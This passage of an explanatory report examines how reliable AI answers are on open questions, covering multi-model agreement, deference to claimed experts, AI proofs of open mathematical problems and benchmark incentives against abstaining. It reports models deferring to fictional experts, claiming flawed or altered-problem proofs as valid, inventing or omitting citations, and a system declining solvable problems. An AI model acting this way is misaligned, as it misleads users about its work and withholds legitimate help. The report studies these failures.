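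Consulting each other therefore made the agents unanimous more often, but it made their unanimity weaker evidence that the answer was right, because the final vote doesn't show whether they had agreed at the start. On the US medical exam questions, a unanimous final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had also agreed at the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had begun two against one.

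### Changing an answer for an expert

How far a model defers depends on who supposedly disagrees with it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and added that a group of experts, friends or other language models had all given a certain answer. The groups were fictional, and their answer was wrong half the time. This is how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had supposedly given it:

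| Task | Nine experts | Nine other models | No group mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The last column gives the range of the models' ordinary error rates. It suggests that nine other models changed few answers on the first two tasks, while nine experts changed many. When an expert and another model disagreed, the models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they switched to the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time.

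Deferring to nine unanimous experts is usually sensible, and the models had no information showing that these nine were unreliable. But deferring is risky because a prompt can describe a consensus that doesn't exist. If one model wrongly writes that specialists agree, and a user pastes that into another model, the second may well agree, giving the user two matching answers that both rest on the first model's mistake.

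In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) examined whether changing an answer does more good than harm. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, either anonymous or specialised in the field, disagreed. The other assistant gave no reasons.

A model that gets 90 of 100 answers right and then abandons 10% of those right answers loses nine, so it has to correct nine of its ten wrong answers to break even. In general, a model with initial accuracy a gains only if the rate at which it corrects wrong answers is more than a / (1 − a) times the rate at which it abandons right ones. None of the five main models met this threshold when the specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers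 when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the anonymous assistant did. Among four newer models tested on a smaller set, only Claude Opus 4.8 met the threshold.

The threshold drops to one when a model is right half the time, so challenging it may do less harm on questions it often gets wrong. Tang and Lin could not test this on open questions because they needed known answers to tell a correction from a new mistake.

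### When agreement is still informative

Correlated votes provide some evidence, though it is weak. In Kohli's test, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time and other answers 63.1%. Nine matching answers are still not near-certain, because unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent.

Unanimity also becomes less reliable as questions get harder. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. When all eight matched, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on ordinary medical exam questions and 79.0% of the time on expert-level ones. A lawyer therefore can't assume that unanimous answers will be right as often on a point no court has decided as they were on a benchmark.

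Agreement between two systems is a better sign that an answer is right if they were trained differently or used different evidence. Using models from different companies is not enough, since Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair on Kohli's panel. A decision model and a generative model differ more, and requiring them to agree roughly halved the wrong citations in Demir's test. A model that searched a case database and one that answered from memory would probably also be a better pair than two that read the same web page.

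Comparing the models' reasons also helps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time, but the medical concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. When two models reach the same conclusion from different premises, they may have found separate support for it, or they may have picked the same plausible answer and justified it afterwards. A user has to check the premises to tell which happened.

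An outside check on an answer is better than another vote for it. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, and right ones 3% to 6%. A change was therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers stayed the same, so an unchanged answer proved little. Some outside checks are much stronger, such as running a proof checker on a mathematical proof that three models agree on.

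### When disagreement is more useful

If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, at least one is wrong, however similar their training. Disagreement is also more notable when models usually make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes cast before any discussion to decide which answers a clinician should review. A user can do much the same by asking each model in a fresh conversation, without mentioning what the others said.

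A split vote doesn't show which models are right. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure doesn't show that the group nearly always knew the answer.

Disagreement between models doesn't show that a question is open, because one model may have missed a case. On a legal question, the user should compare the authorities cited as well as the conclusions. If two models answer that no court has ruled and a third cites a controlling decision, the user should read that decision. If it exists, is still good law and decides the point, the third model is right, even though the other two agree with each other.

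## How do models handle open research problems?

In 2025 and early 2026, most of the convincing answers that models gave to open research problems were wrong, answered a different question or repeated a published solution. The best systems have since proved several famous conjectures. Mathematicians can rely on many of these results because a computer program has checked every step, a kind of check that law and medicine don't have.

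### Five hundred unanswered questions

Some questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, go unanswered for years. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such questions to build a test with no answer key. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had plenty of views and votes. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one. A second model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right. Filtering on these judgments left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500.

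Nie and colleagues screened the answers with "validators", which are language models prompted to look for reasons to reject an answer. The main validator, based on OpenAI's o3, first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. It made each judgement three times, and an answer had to pass every time.

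The researchers needed known answers to test the validators, so they used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. About 13% of models' answers to these were right. When the researchers simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the answers, 13% of those it approved were right, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. The figure was 31% for the main validator and 40% for the strictest combination of models, which also rejected three-quarters of the right answers. That combination's overall accuracy was 85%, but a validator that rejected everything would have scored 87%.

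On the 500 unanswered questions, 15% of the answers from the best model, o3-pro, passed the main validator. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. By 22 September 2025, experts and some of the people who asked the questions had checked answers to 91 of the 144 and found correct ones for only 10. The share of all 144 with a correct answer is probably higher than 10 in 91, because wrong answers are easier to identify and reviewers tend to finish them first. But even if all 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer, the total would be 63 of 144, or 44%.

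Nie and colleagues say the wrong answers often cited references that don't exist, though they give no count. The validator missed these references because it used reasoning models that weren't specialised for web search. This fits the suspicion that models invent more sources when real ones are scarce, but the study had no comparison group of questions with known answers.

The count is current only as of September 2025, because the models tested are now obsolete and the researchers set up a public website where experts could continue checking. They also acknowledge that some questions may have been open for lack of attention rather than because they were difficult.

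### Open because nobody had found the answer

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers, left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through his writings. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that labels each one open or solved. At the end of October 2025, it listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open.

That month, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed, and Weil deleted the post after a backlash.

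The false claim came from a person's description of the result, but the search itself was useful. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke accurately reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. Mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that were already solved, so a tool that finds old solutions can save them a lot of time.

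On Bloom's site, "open" meant roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one. In his post, Weil took it to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Similarly, the reliability of a lawyer's report that no court has ruled on a point depends on how thoroughly the lawyer searched.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, and a separate part of the system checks it and can reject it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how human mathematicians judged the answers that passed.

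| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Of the 200 answers people could mark, 137 were fundamentally flawed, although all of them had passed Aletheia's check. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Usually Aletheia had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term that has several accepted meanings. In other cases the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which could make the problem trivial.

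Eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of these solutions in its search and worked out the other three itself. Three of the five new results solved only part of a problem, and one of the two complete solutions followed immediately from existing theorems. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

Calling 13 out of 700 a success rate would be misleading, since Aletheia was not the first to solve most of the 13. Some of the 488 answers it rejected may also have been correct, but nobody marked them. Still, expert time is scarce, so a system that withholds 70% of its answers is much more useful than one that submits them all.

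Checking whether a solution was new took longer than checking whether it was right. The team at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell as they searched further and consulted outside experts. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. By then, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had found the same counterexample as Aletheia.

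Aletheia's logs showed no sign that it had copied the three solutions it produced itself. Feng and colleagues warn that it might still have learned them in training and reproduced them without attribution, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

### Problems with unpublished proofs

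Researchers can avoid memorised answers and still have an answer key by using problems they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such questions from their own research in *First Proof* (February 2026) and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week, so the questions were still open problems for everyone else, including models.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, with some human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the attempts have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. A wrong proof can therefore convince even specialists at a leading AI company for a while.

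In the more formal second round, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, without human help during the test. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems, and one solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

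The referees often complained that the solutions gave great detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest ones. In some solutions, the only justification for a key step was that it followed from "standard arguments". Others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, a problem courts have also found in legal briefs. Several solutions to one problem used phrasing, terminology and even labels from a published paper by the person who posed the problem, without citing it.

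For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers gave wrong answers negative marks so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a bad proof. First Proof (2026) announced the results, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores for all five systems.

| System | Main models | Problems solved, out of 10 |
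|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. Academics built ProofCouncil, which calls several models many times and checks their work. It cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

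Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five problems and scored zero on each. Other systems solved all five, so the problems were within reach of current AI. Three of Siege's five submitted solutions were correct, compared with seven of Astra's ten. Siege's caution therefore did not make its answers more reliable than Astra's, though the samples are too small to conclude much. Every solution that Humanize submitted contained major errors, despite the penalty for wrong answers.

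### Asking for a proof of something false

Someone who asks a model to prove a conjecture can't be sure that the conjecture is true. The request assumes that a proof exists, much as Steven Schwartz's prompts in *Mata* assumed that there were cases supporting his side.

*BrokenMath* (2025) tested what models do when asked to prove false statements, using plausible but false theorems that another language model had made by altering true ones. The best reply would disprove the false statement and recover the original theorem, while the worst would give a convincing proof of something untrue. Models were more likely to accept the false statement when they struggled to solve the original problem, which is a bad sign for open problems, since these are usually the hardest. Several remedies reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

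A newer test, BrokenArXiv, uses false versions of results from recent research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model gets no points if it claims to prove the false statement, and two if it says that it can't find a proof, that its proof is incomplete, or that it has changed the statement. Some models change the problem less openly, by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a concept and calling the change "standard". The resulting proof may be valid, as 50 of Aletheia's answers were, but it proves a different statement.

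Experts' confidence in a conjecture doesn't remove this risk. Computer scientists have wondered since the late 1960s how fast a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers, called matrices. For two n-by-n matrices, the number of steps in the best possible method grows roughly as n to the power ω. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω was 2. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Anyone who had earlier asked a model to prove that ω = 2 was unknowingly asking it to prove something false. A model that replied that many experts believed ω = 2 would have correctly reported a mistaken opinion.

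### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. All ten results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

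OpenAI's next release gives a better idea of the failure rate. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover around 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, 14 more proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. This is a much better record than Aletheia's 137 flawed answers out of 200, but mathematicians had only had four days to find mistakes. Complete Lean proofs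 accompanied 42% of the results, and human readers still had to check the rest.

More proofs followed in November. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI then released, on the same day, separate proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had long considered this question a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The two proofs give slightly different lower bounds on how hard the VNP problems are.

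### How a proof checker replaces authority

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture illustrates the value of a computer-checked proof. Most large quantum speedups rely on a hidden pattern in the input, such as the repeating pattern a quantum computer can use to factor large numbers. Such patterns almost never occur in random inputs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could still be exponentially faster on random inputs.

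They turned this into a question about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial's value varies a good deal from one input to another, at least one variable must have substantial influence, meaning that changing it alone tends to change the value noticeably. The conjectured minimum for that influence doesn't depend on the number of variables. It can shrink as the degree, d, grows, but only at a polynomial rate, where d is the largest number of different variables multiplied together in any one term.

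Aaronson and Ambainis showed that if this is true, a quantum computer has at most a polynomial advantage on yes-or-no questions for most inputs. The advantage is in how many times the computer must read its input. For example, if an ordinary computer needed a million reads, a quantum computer might need only a thousand, the square root of a million, but not as few as 20, roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million.

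Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an attempted proof he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong. On 6 November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had found a correct proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) came with a complete version of the proof in Lean.

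To use Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions, or theorems it has already checked. The writer can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", but Lean flags any theorem that depends on one. Lean would not accept the two tricks that First Proof's referees complained about most, which were claiming that a step follows from "standard arguments" and citing a paper that doesn't contain the result.

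Once Lean accepts a proof, readers don't need to trust PSI, Anthropic's model or a referee to know that the steps are valid.

Checking by other models gives much weaker assurance. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed that it had solved a problem and that a known bound could be tightened. The record showed that all three models checking the proof had rejected it, but only two had found fault with it. The third had returned a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection.

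### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but mistakenly defines "even" as "divisible by four". Lean would accept a valid proof, because the sum of two multiples of four is a multiple of four. The proof would not cover even numbers that aren't divisible by four, such as 2 and 6.

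Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch is more likely when a problem needs many new definitions. One of OpenAI's main results concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake.

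*OEIS Open* (2026) points out that a wrongly formalised conjecture is probably easier to settle than the real one, so such mistakes may be more common among the problems that a model solves. It also mentions an earlier project in which people reviewed all 44 conjectures that a system had resolved and found no mistakes of this kind. The collection *Formal Conjectures* (2026) includes easy cases alongside hard ones to help catch such mistakes. If a model disproves an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

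Lean also can't check whether a result is new or whose ideas it uses. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification would not have helped them find earlier solutions to the Erdős problems or detect ideas that Aletheia might have learned in training and reproduced without credit.

Even the best systems often fail to credit earlier work. In First Proof's third round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the referees thought that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions had adequate citations, so more searching and checking can fix part of the problem.

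A proof that omits its sources is unfair to the earlier researchers and makes old ideas seem new to readers, which is the reverse of the error that Zyskind found. It also leaves other researchers without the papers they would need to understand the method or build on it.

### When "open" is out of date

In tests of abstention, models easily recognised famous unsolved problems because so many documents describe them as unsolved. Such documents can now mislead a model about the Riemann hypothesis. Almost everything written about it predates the proof, and a model's training data ends some time before people use the model. A model that relies on memory may therefore call the problem open, as it was for more than 160 years.

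People also have trouble keeping up with what AI can do. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) begins at a dinner where someone asked how long it would be until an AI proved the hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and woke the next morning to news of a 17.4-million-line proof in Lean.

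Lists of open problems go out of date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, reclassified four of them because researchers had solved them in 2026. A model trained on the earlier version could wrongly describe all four as open. Anyone who used that version to test whether models admit ignorance would have marked a correct solution as a mistake.

A web search helps, but it may return ten old pages that describe a problem as open and one new page with the proof, so going by the majority would give the wrong answer. The model has to check the pages' dates and look for a proof. Its answer also has to include the date of its information, as in "I know of no proof as of June 2026," because "this problem is unsolved" becomes false once someone finds a proof.

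### Why law has no proof checker

Mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is true usually accept the same axioms and definitions, so a valid proof ends the argument, but lawyers often disagree about the premises. In the ethanol case, the disputed premises ranged from the meaning of earlier decisions to the value of protecting competition. A program could check that "Nebraska should recognise the claim" follows from one set of premises and that the opposite follows from another, but these checks would not settle which set to accept when competent lawyers would defend both.

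Translating the question into code would also mean deciding much of it. Before a program could apply Hart's rule against vehicles in the park to the toy motor-car, someone would have to define "vehicle" to include or exclude the toy. In mathematics, experts can often confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one before anyone finds a proof. When a court faces a question of first impression, though, the right reading of the words is often what the parties want it to decide.

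Even a flawless legal argument would not bind a judge. The Riemann hypothesis is true or false whether or not anyone proves it, but Nebraska's answer on section 766A became law because its Supreme Court gave it. A lawyer can still use software to check parts of an argument, such as whether a case exists or a quotation is accurate. Liu and colleagues found that these checks are less reliable on what a case decided, so someone still has to read the cases and decide whether they support the conclusion.

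## Why do models answer instead of abstaining, and can training change it?

Models answer when they should abstain partly because most tests, and much of their training, reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know". Changing the training makes small models noticeably better at judging how far to trust an answer. But researchers have shown this only on questions that have answers, so it is unclear whether the same training helps a model recognise when no authority, such as a court, has settled a question.

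### Errors that come from predicting text

Researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), explains why such errors would appear even if the training text contained no mistakes.

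They start with a task that is easier than writing: labeling statements such as "Kalai's birthday is 7 March" as valid or false. Half of the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible errors, the model labels a statement valid when that probability is above 1/E.

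How often the model mislabels statements then sets a minimum for how often it writes false ones:

errors in writing ≥ 2 × mislabelled statements − V/E − δ

The first two quantities are shares, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of statements the model would label valid in its own output and the share it would label valid in real text.

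The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mislabelling. If the model labels a false statement valid, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the labelling test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the labelling error rate. If the model labels valid statements false, it has given them too little probability. A calibrated model gives the missing probability to other statements it rates unlikely, and nearly all of those are false.

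A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model mislabelled 10% of statements as valid or invalid, at least 19.5% of its replies would be wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear very often in the training text. The result about error rates extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or replies such as "I don't know".

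The theory predicts errors about an obscure ruling that only one document mentions, just as it does for a birthday mentioned only in an obituary. But it doesn't fully explain invented citations. Published works usually appear in several places, so models should get them right fairly often, yet false references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

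These errors are avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make them. Later training could teach models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer, but the usual way of grading them encourages them to answer anyway.

### Why guessing wins

Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, answering earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering is still better at 1%, so a model gets the highest average score by never abstaining.

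Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model scores chatbot replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for one that is fair but contains factual errors.

This kind of grading can rank the less reliable model first. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

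| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini with 21.8% accuracy. Its error rate also rose to 76.7%, so one sentence in the prompt was enough to make it answer almost every question.

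It is plausible that benchmarks cause models to guess, but the evidence is indirect. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data and training methods, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much this affects abstention. The experiments described below, which change the training reward, provide more direct evidence.

### A rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

The obvious remedy is to take marks off for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

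p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner therefore sets

L = t / (1 − t)

If the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy. Demir's cost formula leads to the same rule, with k in place of L.

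Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question and adding it to the benchmarks that developers already care about, rather than creating another test for false statements. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
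|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors, but a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the scoring included the stated penalty, the safeguard improved every score.

Models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

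### When neither answer is right

The proof that guessing beats abstaining assumes that the grader would mark some answer right. In January 2026, the question "Does Nebraska recognise a claim under section 766A?" arguably had no right answer, because the state's courts had not decided. If "yes" and "no" are both wrong, a guess and an abstention both score zero under ordinary grading. But a model rarely has enough information to rule out a court decision, and even a small chance of one gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining.

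The penalty handles this fairly well. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a Nebraska court has ruled and, if one has, an 80% chance that it said yes. "Yes" then has a 48% chance of being right, so with a penalty of 3 the model should abstain.

But the rule gives no marks for the most useful reply, "no Nebraska court has decided this," if the grader treats it as an abstention. Unlike "I don't know," that reply gives a lawyer information about the law, and it may be false. A better scheme would treat it as an answer, worth 1 if no court had ruled and −3 if one had. Somebody would then have to establish that no court had ruled, which would take a long time.

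Kalai and colleagues describe their division of responses into right, wrong and abstaining as deliberately simple, and would like future tests to handle hedged answers. Even such tests would be hard to apply to whether Nebraska *should* recognise the claim. Dworkin would say this question has a right answer, but no examiner could write an answer key for it that every competent lawyer would accept.

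### Raters who dislike doubt

Human preferences are a second cause of overconfident answers. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike hedging, the chatbot learns to avoid it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down expressions of doubt, though they did not particularly favour expressions of certainty. A reward model also scored hedged statements lowest, at an average of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for statements with an expression of certainty and 4.03 for plain statements. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical replies. Reward models consistently rated the version with the higher confidence score above the other, even when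 the reply was the worse of a pair.

Later reward models have the same problem. Ideally, a reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All the models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

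The researchers significantly reduced the bias in every model with a correction based on that model's internal activity. After the correction, the models preferred unhedged answers when they had ranked those answers correctly, and hedged answers when they had not. This is close to ideal and suggests the bias can be fixed.

Some preference for directness is reasonable, since "Paris" is a better answer than "I'm not certain, but Paris". The researchers also added the hedges to the front of existing answers, which may read less naturally than doubt that comes from the evidence. But an accurate answer to an open question has to express doubt, so this bias counts against the best answers. Developers can evidently overcome it, and may have overcorrected with GPT-6 Astra, which often abstained on the Arctic questions.

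A third possible cause, a conjecture that none of these studies tested, is that written text seldom records that no source exists. Nebraska's courts publish their decisions, for example, but nobody publishes a list of the questions they haven't decided. Models may therefore see many examples of lawyers citing a case and few of lawyers reporting that there is none to cite. This idea fits the models' strong results on famous unsolved problems, which many documents describe as unsolved. Adding more text that reports missing answers probably wouldn't be enough, because Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate applies even when the training text is free of mistakes and contains many abstentions.

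### Teaching a reward model to prefer abstention

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tried to correct reward models for legal work. Their benchmark, LegalRewardBench, uses 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question has six sets of ten passages. Three sets include the passage that supports the answer. The other three leave out that passage and everything else from the same part of the source book.

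Four models answered every question from every set, which produced 2,400 replies. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each reply as an attempt or an abstention, and judged whether the attempts were supported, correct and complete. Franzone and colleagues then compared pairs of replies to the same question and passages. If the supporting passage was present, they ranked an attempt above an abstention, and a better attempt above a worse one. If it was missing, they ranked an abstention above any attempt, even a correct one. After they dropped the ties, 1,220 pairs remained.

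They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. They also used general pairs from an existing benchmark about answering from retrieved documents. The table shows how often two of the models scored the preferred reply higher than the rejected one in new legal pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

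| Training pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, balanced for length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and legal, balanced for length | 81.4% | 84.9% |

Training on the original legal pairs barely helped, which Franzone and colleagues attribute to the length of the replies. Abstentions tend to be shorter than complete legal answers, so a model can learn to prefer a certain length instead of checking the passages. The researchers rewrote abstentions and rejected replies to resemble good answers in length and structure, and accuracy rose by 17 to 20 points over the original pairs. The rewritten abstentions followed templates, so some of the gain may come from the model recognising their wording.

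The trained Ministral model also did better on questions about US law. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had answered "yes" almost every time. After training, its accuracy rose from 0.3% to 74.2% on questions whose correct answer was "no", but fell from 100% to 60.7% on those whose correct answer was "yes". On US bar exam questions it gained 4.3 points, well within the margin of error. Two larger Qwen models gained less than three points on either test.

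This is weaker evidence of transfer from Victorian to US law than it appears. The training included general pairs, which had helped more than the original legal ones, so the improvement may have little to do with Victorian law. The US questions also had answers, so they tested whether a model could pick the right conclusion rather than whether it would abstain when it should.

Models did all the labelling for the benchmark. Four of them mostly agreed, but no legal expert checked the labels. Franzone and colleagues also tested only how models rank existing replies, and a model that ranks an abstention above an answer may still not write one itself.

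### Rewarding accurate confidence

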